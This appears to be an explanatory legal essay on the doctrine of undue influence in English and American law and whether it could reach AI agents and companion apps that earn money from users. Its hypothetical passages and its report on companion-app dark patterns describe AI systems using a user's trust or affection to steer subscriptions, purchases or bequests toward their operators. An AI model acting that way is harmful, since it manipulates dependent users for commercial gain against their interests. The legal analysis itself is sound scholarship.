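# Undue influence as a test for AI agents that get money from their users

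## What is undue influence, and why ask about it for AI agents?

Undue influence is a doctrine of English law, and of legal systems derived from it, that lets a court undo a gift or contract because someone misused their influence over the person who made it. Usually that person trusted whoever influenced them, as a patient trusts a doctor or an old man trusts the neighbour who cooks for him. Often nobody lied or made a threat, and the person understood the document and wanted to sign it at the time. The court may still hold that their consent should not fairly count as their own free decision.

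The doctrine comes from equity, the body of rules that the Court of Chancery developed to correct common-law results that its judges found unconscionable. The leading modern statement is in the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), a group of eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for the debts of their husbands or their husbands' companies. In the main opinion, Lord Nicholls described the aim as ensuring that one person does not abuse their influence over another. To find out whether that happened, a judge looks into "how the intention was produced", a phrase Lord Nicholls took from an 1807 judgment. He thought nobody could make the test much more precise, because people acquire and use influence over each other in too many ways.

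Influencing someone is not wrong in itself. Lord Nicholls warned judges against condemning a husband who talks up the prospects of his business when he needs a loan, since some hopeful exaggeration is to be expected. But a husband misuses his wife's trust if she has left the couple's finances to him and he makes a choice for both of them that puts his own interests ahead of hers. He may do this without visibly persuading her, because someone who trusts an adviser that much tends to agree to whatever the adviser proposes.

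### A gift that nobody asked for

*Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), decided by the England and Wales Court of Appeal, shows how broadly the doctrine of undue influence can apply. Dennis Pritler was a retired teacher in his seventies who lived alone in Essex. In 1998 a neighbour, Susan Osborn, found him clinging to the railings outside a supermarket and helped him home. She began to do his shopping, visited him in hospital after a fall, and later brought him two meals a day. In September 1999, back in hospital, he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money. The gift came to £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets, and the sale left him facing a tax bill of almost £50,000. He died that November, and a cousin sued for the money.

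The trial judge upheld the gift because he found that it was Pritler's own idea, that Pritler had been considering it for nearly a year and could still decide for himself, and that Osborn had not pressed for it. The Court of Appeal accepted those findings but set the gift aside. Both sides agreed that the relationship and the size of the gift together raised a presumption of undue influence, which stands unless the recipient rebuts it. Osborn could not rebut it, because nobody had told Pritler how much he was giving away or what he would have left. Osborn did lie to the family's solicitors, but only after Pritler's death, so the lies cannot have led to the gift. The judges added that they would have set the gift aside even if Osborn's conduct had been blameless. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* summarises a later case in which the same court again took the view that judges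 can undo a transaction even when the person who gained from it did nothing wrong.

This is a strong thing to do to a competent adult's decision, and judges have been uneasy about it. In the classic case, *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given it almost all her property. Lord Justice Lindley found no pressure beyond her training, her vows and the rules she had accepted, and admitted that applying the doctrine to her was "going a long way". Lord Justice Bowen gave what seems the best reply to the objection that the doctrine is paternalistic. He said that the donor keeps every right to give her property away, and that the restriction falls on the conscience of the recipient, who may not keep the gift unless the donor had a real chance to take outside advice and think independently.

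When a court finds undue influence, it sets the transaction aside, and the money or property goes back. Such a transaction is voidable, which means it stands until the wronged person, or their estate, asks a court to undo it. Someone who got the money from the first recipient may also have to repay it. Osborn had passed £106,000 to her son, and the parties accepted that if she had to refund the money, he had to refund what he had received. Setting a transaction aside is not a punishment, and although the police looked into the Pritler affair, nobody faced charges.

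### Fraud, duress, incapacity and unconscionable dealing

Several other doctrines let people out of gifts and bargains, and they are easy to confuse. A 1937 English case, which Lord Hodge retold in the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), involves two of them. Joseph Wetton forged signatures on a guarantee from his family's company to get a lorry on hire purchase. This was fraud because a false belief led the finance company to hand over the lorry.

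When the forgery came out, the finance company's representative wanted a genuine guarantee. He stressed how serious the matter was for Joseph, knowing that Joseph's brother feared a prosecution would kill their sick father. The family company signed. Nobody deceived the family at this stage; they gave in to a threat, and that is duress. A person under duress usually weighs the alternatives and knows "only too well" what they are doing, as the High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) puts it. (The judge in 1937 in fact called the Wetton case undue influence, because duress then covered only violence and threats of violence. Lord Hodge treated it as duress. The borders have moved, and older cases do not always sit where a modern reader would look for them.)

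Incapacity concerns the state of the person's mind and does not require a wrongdoer. A woman with advanced dementia who signs over her house, thinking the paper is a receipt for a parcel, lacks capacity whether or not anyone led her to sign. Pritler had capacity, but in the Court of Appeal's view he lacked independence.

The doctrine closest to undue influence is unconscionable dealing, in which one party exploits another's serious disadvantage. The two may be strangers. Lord Hodge's example is someone who knowingly makes a deal with a person who is elderly, ill and drunk. The Australian judges adopted an earlier formulation of the difference, in which the victim's will is not independent under undue influence, but may be perfectly independent in an unconscionable bargain, where the stronger party takes unfair advantage of the victim's position. The same facts can satisfy both doctrines,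 as the court found in *Thorne*, where a wealthy property developer had his fiancée sign agreements just before and soon after their wedding.

The UK Supreme Court has stressed that neither doctrine gives relief merely because one side had more bargaining power. A technology company is richer and better informed than its customers, but a customer who proves only that would not get relief under either doctrine.

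### What a rule against lying can miss

Here, an AI agent is an AI system that advises a user or acts for them, including by recommending or making payments. The operator is the company that offers the system to the user and sets its commercial aims. Suppose someone has talked to such an agent every day for a year about money, health and a failing marriage, and the agent then recommends an insurance policy. Everything in the recommendation is true, the price is on the screen, and a notice discloses the operator's commission, so a lawyer would find no deception. But the user may have bought the policy only because this agent proposed it, and would have turned down the same recommendation from a stranger. This resembles the situation Lord Nicholls described, which is why the doctrine looks worth trying on AI.

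Private-law scholars are interested in these services for a similar reason, according to Paterson and Bant's *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* (2026). The services use data about the user to shape their help, and the same personalisation could exert undue influence on the user's choices. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, and that such systems cultivate the trust and delegation that courts look for in a fiduciary, someone legally bound to put another person's interests first within a defined role. Existing rules may leave much of this uncovered. *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms*, an analysis in Tech Policy Press, tested four imagined AI assistants against British law and found significant gaps in all four cases, including one that involved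 financial loss and weakened consumer autonomy.

How strong the influence is remains an empirical question. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that systems that adapt to a user's personality and tastes may gain influence over the user's behaviour. This claim is tentative, since the paper also notes how little systematic research exists on the harms.

The worry about undue influence extends beyond products sold as AI companions, because people can also come to use general-purpose chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes a woman in Massachusetts who began using AI in 2023 to work out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose chatbot, had exchanged declarations of love. "It just kind of happened,"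 she said. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common such relationships are.

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) a feature that lets its agents complete purchases, with the user's approval and a security check each time. It was offered first to subscribers to one of its paid plans in the United States. OpenAI said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them to decide what to buy. Requiring approval is a good defence against an agent that spends without permission, but a much weaker one against undue influence. It records that the user agreed, as Pritler did when he signed three of the four cheques himself, but not how the user came to want the purchase.

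Criminals also use AI to run romance scams or imitate a relative's voice on the telephone. The law of fraud already covers these frauds on strangers, even if the criminals are hard to catch. The harder question is about the user's own AI agent, which a lawful business supplies and the user has chosen to rely on.

### How the money moves

Subscriptions are the most obvious way for AI agents to get money from their users. The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, examined five companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) and counted 276 dark patterns, meaning design choices that likely manipulate users for the developer's benefit. Three of the apps score the user's "relationship" with a character, and a higher score unlocks features such as more intimacy. The apps also push paid tiers hard, and some of the premium features did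 not work properly. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot easily confirm how far these designs succeed in manipulating people. They infer the designers' intent from the choice of known manipulative techniques, which is reasonable but doesn't show that the techniques work.

In-app gifts work on a smaller scale: the user buys a virtual present for the character, and the operator keeps the money.

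Recommendations can also earn money, through a sales commission or a placement fee. Nichols (2026), in *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration*, reports that merchants who use the shop-building service Shopify can now advertise inside ChatGPT in the United States. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, would prohibit undisclosed promotion within emotional or companionable exchanges, arguing that the user can no longer tell a sales pitch from an intimate conversation.

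However, an operator does not earn money from every purchase its agent makes. *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026) relays a CNBC report that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet transactions for now. These arrangements also change quickly. Two days before the Wallet announcement, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reported that the company had ended an earlier checkout scheme. Anyone judging a particular suggestion would have to find out who stood to be paid for it on that day.

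That leaves donations, investments and bequests. An agent might encourage a user to give to a cause its operator supports, to buy into a fund in which the operator has a stake, or to leave the operator money in a will. (The AI system cannot inherit, since it is not a legal person.) These examples are hypothetical, but they are much closer than a monthly fee to the transfers in the old cases. A subscription of £10 a month is far smaller than Pritler's £297,005, and courts are slow to suspect small, ordinary payments. Bequests are a familiar setting for the doctrine. LexisNexis' *Interview with Theresa Donnelly*, a New Zealand specialist in elder law, lists undue influence and incapacity among the traditional grounds for challenging a will.

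### Who influences, who designs and who gets paid

Pritler trusted Susan Osborn, her own conduct built that trust, and she received the money. Courts usually find all of this in one person. With an AI agent, these roles are divided between different parties. The AI system talks with the user and does the influencing. The operator designs that influence by choosing how the system behaves and what commercial aims it serves. The payment goes to the operator or a merchant, never to the AI system. The operator's aims also need not match the user's interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) observes that what raises a company's revenue does not necessarily benefit its users.

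Judges have dealt with one kind of split, where one person exerts the influence and another holds the benefit. In the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), a woman had joined her partner in remortgaging their home for £384,000, and the trial judge found that she did so under his undue influence. The bank had not influenced anyone, but it knew that £39,500 of the loan would pay off the partner's own car loan and credit card. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to put the bank on inquiry, meaning that it had to take protective steps before relying on her consent. It had not taken them, so she could have the bank's mortgage set aside.

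A merchant who pays for a recommendation is in a position similar to the bank's. It may know nothing of the conversation that produced the sale, and it has usually given the user a real product in return. The High Court of Australia noted that giving something in return raises additional issues when a third party did the influencing. The operator has a much weaker claim to ignorance because it designed the agent, whereas a bank has no such role in a husband's influence over his wife. When the agent sells the operator's own subscription, the operator also collects the money. The main unusual feature of that case is that the influencer is not a person. Paterson and Bant point out that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans.

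## When do courts presume undue influence?

Undue influence usually happens in private between two people. The one who gained from it will deny it, and the other is often dead by the time of a trial. Direct proof is hardly ever available, so judges also accept indirect proof. The claimant (the person who wants the transaction undone, or someone acting for their estate) shows a relationship of a certain kind and a transaction that looks odd for that relationship. The judge then infers undue influence unless whoever benefited gives a good explanation. Lawyers call this inference the presumption of undue influence.

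### The English test

The presumption helps when the influence came from the relationship itself. A claimant with evidence of threats or open pressure does not need it. In *Etridge*, the House of Lords illustrated this with *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), in which a father short of money got his children to secure his mortgage debts with property they were due to receive under their parents' marriage settlement. The children won even though the judge had no direct evidence that their father had pressed them. None of them was fully free of his control, none seemed to know anything about business, and he never came to court to give his side.

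Lord Nicholls stated the reasoning as a general test. The claimant must prove that they placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that the other party gained ascendancy over them. They must also prove that the transaction calls for explanation, meaning that the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily account for it. The evidential burden then shifts to the other party, who can expect to lose unless they produce evidence against the inference of undue influence.

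Even when the presumption applies, the claimant keeps the burden of proof, which is the duty to persuade the judge in the end. Lord Nicholls compared the presumption to the rule that lets a court infer negligence from certain accidents. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, that is evidence of negligence until the warehouse owner explains it. Similarly, an unexplained gift to a trusted adviser is evidence that the adviser misused the trust, and the judge weighs it with the other evidence.

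English judges have refused to limit the test to a fixed list of relationships. They look at how much trust one person placed in the other, whatever the relationship is called. Trust is not essential, since the doctrine also covers the exploitation of a vulnerable person. Lord Nicholls listed terms that judges had used, including reliance, dependence, domination and control, and thought that none covered every case. So a relationship with an AI agent would not fall outside the test merely because it is new.

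### Doctors, solicitors, spouses and banks

In a few relationships the claimant does not have to prove trust. English courts presume that a parent has influence over a child, a guardian over a ward, a trustee over a beneficiary, a solicitor over a client, and a doctor over a patient. This presumption is irrebuttable, so a solicitor cannot escape it by proving that the client never trusted lawyers. Lord Nicholls explained that in such relationships one side is vulnerable and dependent, and would not normally be expected to make the other a substantial gift.

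Judges presume that a doctor had influence over a patient, but not that the doctor misused it. A patient who wants a gift back must still show that the gift calls for explanation, and the doctor may be able to explain it satisfactorily.

Husbands and wives are outside this special group. Judges have long known that a husband may have great influence over his wife and every opportunity to abuse it. But it is not unusual for a wife to give her husband a large benefit out of affection, so presuming influence from marriage alone would cast suspicion on many happy marriages. A wife can still prove that she left the money decisions to her husband, and the court will consider the opportunities for abuse this gave him.

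The presumption does not cover ordinary bank customers either, but for a different reason. A customer normally deals with a bank at arm's length and does not hand over their judgement to it. Lord Nicholls accepted that a banker can come to dominate a customer, but the customer then has to prove this on the facts.

An AI agent that answers questions about symptoms and pensions does some of the work of a doctor and a solicitor, but no English court has added AI agents to the special group. As the law stands, a user, like the wife or the bank customer, would have to show from their dealings with the agent that they actually trusted it.

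### Birthday presents and ordinary fees

The requirement that a transaction call for explanation comes from Lord Justice Lindley's judgment in *Allcard v Skinner*. Lindley said that if someone makes a small gift to a person they trust, the claimant has to show that the recipient actually used their influence, not merely that they had it. The burden of proof shifts to the recipient only when the gift is too large to be explained by friendship, family ties, charity or other "ordinary motives on which ordinary men act".

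In *Etridge* a barrister asked the House of Lords to drop this requirement, so that the relationship alone would raise the presumption. Lord Nicholls refused, because he thought the law would be "rightly open to ridicule" if it presumed that a child's birthday present to a parent, or a client's agreement to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees, was improper. He also held that the worse the deal is for the vulnerable person, the more convincing the explanation has to be.

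For some years, judges had instead asked whether the transaction was to the claimant's "manifest disadvantage". That label was hard to apply to wives who guaranteed their husbands' business debts. On a narrow view, such a wife takes on a serious liability and receives nothing, but on a wider view she has good reason to support the business because it provides for her family. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) reproduces the passage in which Lord Nicholls discarded the label and returned to Lindley's wording. He held that a wife's guarantee does not ordinarily call for explanation, though one given in unusual circumstances might.

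Dennis Pritler's gift was an easy case because gratitude to a helpful neighbour does not readily explain why he gave away almost all his liquid assets and kept too little to be sure of paying the tax.

Most of what AI agents now earn from their users would not raise the presumption, since a monthly subscription looks much like a solicitor's reasonable fee. The requirement exists to limit false positives (legitimate transactions that a test wrongly flags), but it also lets through small payments obtained by manipulation. A user could still try to prove undue influence without the presumption. This may be less difficult than it was for a Victorian claimant, because conversations with an AI agent usually leave a record.

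### How Miss Allcard lost

Lindley's test became the basis of the modern law, but the woman who brought the case did not get her money back. Miss Allcard, the daughter of a wealthy merchant, became a full member of an Anglican sisterhood in 1871. Its rule of poverty required her to give up everything she owned, though she could have given it to her relatives or the poor. Its rule of obedience required her to regard the voice of the superior, Miss Skinner, as the voice of God. Sisters could not consult outsiders without the superior's leave. Within days she had made a will in Miss Skinner's favour, and over the next few years she handed over money and railway stock. The Spectator, reporting on the trial in February 1887, put the total at £8,000, all she then owned.

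She left in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic, and her first Catholic director dissuaded her from asking for the money back. She sued in 1885. The trial judge heard evidence that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer, and rejected her claim. By then Miss Skinner had spent most of the money on the sisterhood's work. On appeal Miss Allcard asked only for what was left, £1,671 of railway stock.

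All three appeal judges in *Allcard v. Skinner* thought that Miss Allcard could have undone her gifts when she left the sisterhood. She had bound herself to obey the recipient and had given away almost all her property, and the sisterhood's rules kept her from getting an outside opinion. But two of the three judges held that she had waited too long. The law report lists their reasons under "Laches" (unreasonable delay) and "Acquiescence" (conduct that amounts to accepting the situation). She had been out of the sisterhood and free to take any advice for about six years, and had not challenged the gifts in that time. Lord Justice Cotton disagreed and would have returned the stock.

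Even if Miss Allcard had claimed promptly, she would have recovered only what Miss Skinner still held, not what the sisterhood had already spent on purposes Miss Allcard shared when she gave it. Someone who stopped using an AI agent and complained about their payments years later could expect to face the same defence of delay.

### American tests

American courts adopted the doctrine from England in the 1800s. They usually presume undue influence when there is a confidential relationship and the circumstances are suspicious. A relationship is confidential if one party trusts, relies on or is dominated by the other enough that courts scrutinize their dealings. The rule appears in section 8.3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Property*, a summary of state law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow but don't have to. The section's commentary gives examples of suspicious circumstances,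 including the donor's poor health, the recipient's part in arranging the gift, secrecy or haste, a lack of disinterested advice, a sharp break with earlier wills, and a result that a reasonable person would find unnatural or unfair.

English judges concentrate on whether the transaction makes sense for the relationship. The American list covers that too, but focuses much more on how the transaction came about. An American court may be more suspicious of a modest gift that the recipient arranged in secret than of a large one that the donor discussed openly for years.

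*Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished* (Spivack, 2010) opens with a Pennsylvania case that has nearly every item on the list. In 1988 Roger Jacobs befriended Rose Lakatosh, an elderly woman who lived alone and saw little of her family. He visited at least once a day, drove her to appointments and did chores. A few months later, he suggested that she give him a power of attorney, which let him act for her in money matters, and she did. She also made a new will that left him all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate. The lawyer who drafted it was Jacobs's second cousin. A tape of the signing showed that she was easily distracted, and she believed that her nephew was trying to kill her. Jacobs used the power of attorney to move $128,565 to himself and a girlfriend whom Lakatosh had never met, while Lakatosh lived in squalor with her sewer bills unpaid. After she died,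 the court refused to accept the will.

The presumption requires suspicious circumstances as well as a confidential relationship. *Wills Usually Are Valid, and Not All Family Influence is "Undue"* describes a 2003 Wisconsin appeal in which a son who held his mother's power of attorney inherited her estate, and his sister challenged the will. The judges agreed that the relationship was confidential, but the son had used his power rarely and scrupulously, for very minor matters, and they found nothing suspicious. Jacobs also held a power of attorney, but the two cases differ in how it was used.

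Florida's courts concentrate on the recipient's part in getting the will made. Under *Carpenter v. Carpenter* (1971), a dispute over a mother's will that favoured her daughter, the presumption arises when someone who gains substantially from a will had a confidential relationship with the person who made it and was active in procuring it. The Florida Supreme Court suggested seven signs of active procurement:

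- the beneficiary was present when the person signed the will;
- the beneficiary was present when the person spoke of wanting to make one;
- the beneficiary recommended the lawyer;
- the beneficiary knew the contents before the signing;
- the beneficiary gave the lawyer instructions;
- the beneficiary found the witnesses;
- the beneficiary kept the will afterwards.

A claimant need not prove all seven signs, and judges may consider others. The signs are useful because witnesses and documents can establish them, whereas nobody can directly observe the dead person's state of mind. Some are weaker evidence against an AI agent than against a person. An assistant that helps with paperwork will often know a document's contents and help arrange the signing, which would mean little unless its operator stood to gain.

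California instead wrote a definition. The San Francisco court began studying undue influence in 2009 because the term lacked a definition, and *Undue Influence* (Quinn, Goldman and colleagues, 2010) reports the results. The state legislature later defined undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will, causes them to act or hold back from acting, and results in inequity (FindLaw, *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*). A court must consider four factors.

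The test has four factors. The first is how vulnerable the victim was, for example because they were old, ill, isolated, upset or dependent on someone else, and whether the influencer was aware of this or ought to have been. The second is the influencer's apparent authority, for example as a relative, carer, spiritual adviser or expert. The third is the influencer's tactics, such as controlling the victim's medication, sleep, company or access to information, or making changes in haste or secrecy. The fourth is the fairness of the result, including what the transaction cost the victim, how far it departed from their earlier intentions, and whether it was proportionate to the services received and the length of the relationship.

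An unfair result alone cannot prove undue influence under this definition. Someone who leaves everything to a friend of six months may have made an unfair will, but it stands without evidence on the other matters. This protects people's freedom to make foolish choices. California's definition also differs from the English doctrine in a way that matters for AI. English law does not strictly require any disadvantage to the victim or any visible persuasion. Pritler's estate got the money back although the gift was his own idea, and Osborn's conduct would be hard to describe as excessive persuasion.

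The list of tactics includes the "use of affection", along with intimidation and coercion. Affection is also what makes most relationships worth having, so a court would need to see that it was used to bring about the transaction. But the wording is broad enough to describe an AI companion that becomes warmer when its user pays. *Assessing Undue Influence* (2016) reports that psychiatrists who give expert opinions on undue influence have found the statute useful, and credits it with clarifying a poorly defined concept.

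### Gifts to carers

All of these tests are hardest to apply to carers. Gratitude to the person who washes and feeds you is a very ordinary motive, so a generous gift may need no explanation. But a carer may also control who visits the patient, what the patient hears and whether the patient eats.

American courts dealt with such gifts long before special statutes existed. In *Rich v. Hallman* (1932), a 76-year-old invalid in Florida had supposedly given her nurse a loan note and the mortgage that secured it. The court presumed undue influence from the confidential relationship and refused to uphold the gift, because the nurse could not show conclusively that it was free of improper influence. *Florida's New Statutory Presumption of Undue Influence*, in the Florida Bar's journal, describes the case as an example of a rule based on public policy, in which judges wanted to discourage people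 in positions of trust from taking gifts at all and accepted that some honest nurses would lose theirs.

Several states have since written presumptions about carers into statute. California's Probate Code presumes fraud or undue influence when a dependent adult signs a will or similar document in favour of a "care custodian" during the period of care, or within 90 days before or after it. The claimant does not have to prove that the adult trusted the carer or that the gift was suspicious. The carer can keep the gift only by disproving fraud and undue influence with clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. A carer who fails must pay the costs of the case. Illinois has a similar presumption for transfers worth more than $20,000 to a caregiver outside the family. Like Lindley's exception, this threshold exempts small gifts, but it sets a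 fixed amount instead of leaving the judge to decide what counts as small.

The main difficulty with such a rule is deciding whom it should cover. In *Bernard v. Foley* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the statute to friends who had looked after a dying woman, though they were not professional carers and there was little reason to treat them as suspects. Horton (2008) notes that the state's chief justice agreed with the result but suggested that the legislature consider changing the law. The legislature later changed it, and California now exempts unpaid carers who already had a personal relationship with the patient. Spivack reports that the *Restatement* similarly does not presume undue influence from a gift to a volunteer carer or an unmarried partner.

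Those exemptions depend on whether the carer was paid and whether the friendship came before the care. They don't help the operator of a commercial AI companion much, because users pay for the companion's company and any friendship began with the service. This does not make the operator a care custodian under the Californian statute, which concerns health and social services to dependent adults, but the reasons for watching paid carers closely apply fairly well to operators too.

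### What the presumption does to the burden of proof

Two courts can presume undue influence on the same facts and still reach different results, because they disagree about what the recipient must then do. Florida has used both main rules. Before 1971, the beneficiary of a suspicious will had to prove that there had been no undue influence. *Carpenter* reduced this to a duty to come forward with a reasonable explanation. Once the beneficiary gave one, the presumption vanished, and the challenger had to prove undue influence by the greater weight of the evidence. The judges worried that the older rule would nearly decide the case in advance, and noted that undue influence is often as hard to disprove as to prove.

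In 2002 the Florida legislature reversed this by declaring that the presumption implements a public policy against the abuse of confidential relationships. Under the state's evidence code, that declaration moves the burden of proof itself to the beneficiary. *Florida's New Statutory Presumption of Undue Influence* defends the change on the ground that the alleged influencer will normally testify that nothing improper happened, and the person who died cannot contradict them. Under the vanishing presumption, a plausible story from the only living witness could be enough to remove the presumption and leave the challenger to prove undue influence without it.

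According to *The New Undue Influence*, an ACTEC Foundation talk by law professors David Horton and Reid Weisbord, most American states now shift the burden of persuasion to whoever defends the gift. The English rule for lifetime gifts is formally milder, because the burden of proof stays with the claimant. The difference decides cases where the evidence is thin or evenly balanced, which the recipient loses under the American majority rule. A Delaware judge, dissenting in a 1998 case that Spivack cites, feared that people who had to prove the absence of undue influence would rarely succeed.

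The burden might be lighter in one way for an AI operator than for a nurse, because the operator has the conversation logs and the records of how it built the product. The argument for shifting the burden is that the recipient knows what happened, and it is stronger for a company that keeps complete records than for a neighbour who remembers a conversation in a hospital ward.

### Wills in England

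English courts do not apply the *Etridge* presumption to wills. Someone who challenges a will must prove coercion, which the Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) describes as pressure that overpowered the will-maker's mind without convincing them that the will was what they wanted. Persuasion is legitimate, even when it is persistent and comes from someone the will-maker depended on. If the facts are consistent with both coercion and legitimate persuasion, the will stands.

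In *Parfitt v Lawless* (1872), the court upheld a will in which a woman left nearly everything to a Catholic priest who had lived in her household as chaplain and for a time heard her confessions. It refused to presume undue influence from the relationship, though a lifetime gift on the same facts would have been very hard to defend. The usual justification for treating wills differently is that people naturally leave their property to those closest to them, who also have the most influence over them, and that they give up nothing during their lifetime by making a will. The counterargument is that a living donor can explain a gift in court, but the maker of a will is dead by the time it takes effect.

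The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reforms for England and Wales, concluded in May 2025 that it had become too difficult to challenge a will for undue influence. Undue influence often happens in private and leaves only circumstantial evidence, from which a court is likely to conclude that the person making the will was legitimately persuaded. The Commission therefore recommended that courts be able to infer undue influence where the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it. The judge would have to consider any relationship of influence, the suspected person's conduct in relation to the will, and the circumstances in which the will was made, and could also consider other factors.

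If the judge drew the inference, the will would fail unless whoever defended it showed that there had probably been no undue influence. The Commission calls this an evidential burden, but it looks heavier than the burden under *Etridge* on the recipient of a lifetime gift, who only has to bring evidence that counters the inference. The judge would also be free not to infer undue influence. Hull & Hull's *Law Commission Recommends Reversing the Onus of Proof for Undue Influence* (2025) compares the proposal with a rule already in force in British Columbia. Under that rule, if a challenger proves that the will-maker depended on someone, or that someone had the potential to dominate them, those who rely on the will must disprove undue influence.

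The draft law would not change the meaning of undue influence in wills. A court would still have to find that the testator's own wishes were overpowered, and trust alone would not be enough. Suppose a lonely man leaves his savings to the operator of his AI companion because the system persuaded him, over many months, that the company deserved them. Persuasion is not coercion, so the reform would matter only by helping a court to suspect that the conversations had gone further than persuasion. If he had instead given the company the money during his lifetime, the gift could fail under *Etridge*.

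Practitioners disagree about how much the proposal would change, even when a person exerts the influence. Phil Collins, a solicitor, points out in *Could undue influence claims have more chance of success* (Today's Wills and Probate) that judges can already infer undue influence from the circumstances. A judge did so in *Schrader*, but a run of successful claims did not follow, and a 2024 claim on similar facts failed. Collins expects shifting the burden of proof to have more effect, because the beneficiary is often the only surviving witness.

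None of this is law yet. The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, welcomed the report in an initial statement, *Government response to the Law Commission report Making a Will*, and promised further announcements "in due course". She used the same phrase in the House of Commons on 30 June 2026 (Hansard, *Modernising Wills*, 2026). By early November the ministry had not published a formal response. *Peers pressure government over electronic wills inaction* (Rose, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee, concerned mainly with electronic wills, wrote to the minister to complain about the delay. Its chair wrote that, after 17 months, a response was due.

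### How often do claims succeed?

The best evidence on how the doctrine works in practice comes from California, where courts must approve most settlements of inheritance disputes and so keep a record of their terms. Horton and Weisbord reviewed 6,817 probate and trust matters from San Francisco and Alameda County and found 175 trial-level cases in which someone alleged undue influence, under 3% of the total.

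A study of 175 cases examined whether recent California laws on undue influence had made a difference. The older remedy only takes the gift back, which is a weak deterrent because most schemes go unchallenged and the worst outcome is having to return the money and pay lawyers. California has therefore added presumptions against carers and people who draft documents in their own favour, a civil claim for elder abuse, and double damages with legal fees for undue influence committed in bad faith. Of the 175 cases, 100 used at least one of these measures.

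Only nine cases reached a verdict. Judges decided eight of them without a jury, and the alleged influencer won all eight. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports that a challenger won one of the nine. No challenger recovered any of the new enhanced remedies.

But 121 cases settled, and Horton and Weisbord could see the terms of 57 of them. For each, they compared what the challenger received with what a complete victory at trial would have brought. In the 2023 draft of the study, which *Jotwell* reviewed, challengers who relied only on the traditional doctrine got an average of 31.5% of that amount, while those who invoked the new laws got 51.9%, a statistically significant difference.

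The *Jotwell* review concludes that the new laws are working, which is plausible because a defendant who risks paying double has a reason to settle for more. But lawyers choose which claims to file, and they may have kept the new ones for their stronger cases, which would produce the same gap. Settlements also depend on what the parties feared a court might do, so they don't establish whether anyone misused their influence. We therefore can't use the study to work out how often the presumption catches guilty people or innocent ones. Nobody seems to have measured either rate, and it is hard to see how anyone could when the main witness is dead.

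For AI operators, the point about deterrence may matter more than the percentages. A company that has to refund only users who complain and win would lose very little by keeping a manipulative product on the market.

### Is the doctrine too vague?

Critics have complained for decades that undue influence has no clear meaning and that judges fill the gap with their own ideas about who deserves an inheritance. The legal scholar Melanie Leslie argued that courts claim to protect people's freedom to leave property as they wish, but strike down wills that offend social norms. Ray Madoff, another legal scholar, thought the doctrine's real function was to keep money in families. Others found bias against women and gay men. Lindley's phrase about "ordinary motives" shows how this can happen. A judge has to decide which motives are ordinary, and may think a bequest to a partner the judge disapproves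 of needs more explaining than one to a nephew.

Spivack goes furthest and would abolish the doctrine for wills, partly for psychological reasons. Spivack thinks courts look for a pure free will that nobody has, since people form their wishes through relationships and depend on each other all the time. In Spivack's view, jurors accept the forms of dependence they know from their own families but see unfamiliar ones as domination, even though people most need the freedom to make a will when their wishes are unusual.

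Spivack applies this to Rose Lakatosh. The doctrine did not protect her while Jacobs was taking her money. The relatives who gained from the court's decision had mostly left her alone, whereas Jacobs had kept her company for a time, and she called him an "angel of mercy". The court might also have rejected the will on other grounds, such as her mental state. Spivack would rather protect old people through criminal investigation and stricter formalities for making wills. These are fair points about timing and the relatives, but they do little for someone like Lakatosh who is of sound mind and signs every form correctly, which is the case the doctrine exists for.

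Horton and Weisbord's data are at least partly evidence against the charge of family bias. Challengers from the dead person's family did no better than other challengers. Marriage did not protect the accused either. In four cases, challengers alleged that a spouse had entered a sham marriage to get the money, in one case less than a week before the owner died. However, the sample comes from two counties around San Francisco Bay, where prejudice against unmarried or same-sex partners is perhaps less likely than anywhere else in America. Most of the cases also ended in settlements rather than reasoned decisions. The older criticism drew largely on published judgments from many states, so the critics and Horton and Weisbord could both be right about the cases they examined.

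The criticism applies fully to close relationships with AI companions, which are highly unconventional. Judges have some shared sense of what a grateful patient gives a nurse or a daughter gives her father, but not yet of what a person ordinarily spends on an AI companion. A judge who finds the attachment absurd may think that any payment needs explaining, while one who sees only a software subscription may never ask how the user came to want it.

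## What shows that a person decided freely?

Once the presumption of undue influence arises, the recipient will usually lose the money unless they can show that the giver made up their own mind. *Tempering the Wind to the Shorn Lamb* (2026), an article for family lawyers, quotes the English judges' standard that the giver must have acted after "full, free and informed thought about it".

Judges treat freedom and information as separate requirements. Susan Osborn lost because nobody had told Dennis Pritler how much he was giving away, but the gift might have failed even if he had been told. In *Etridge*, the House of Lords held that a person can fully understand a large gift and still make it under someone's undue influence. Advice from an outsider is only one piece of evidence. The judge must decide whether the advice had an "emancipating effect", and will be harder to convince if the deal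 was very bad.

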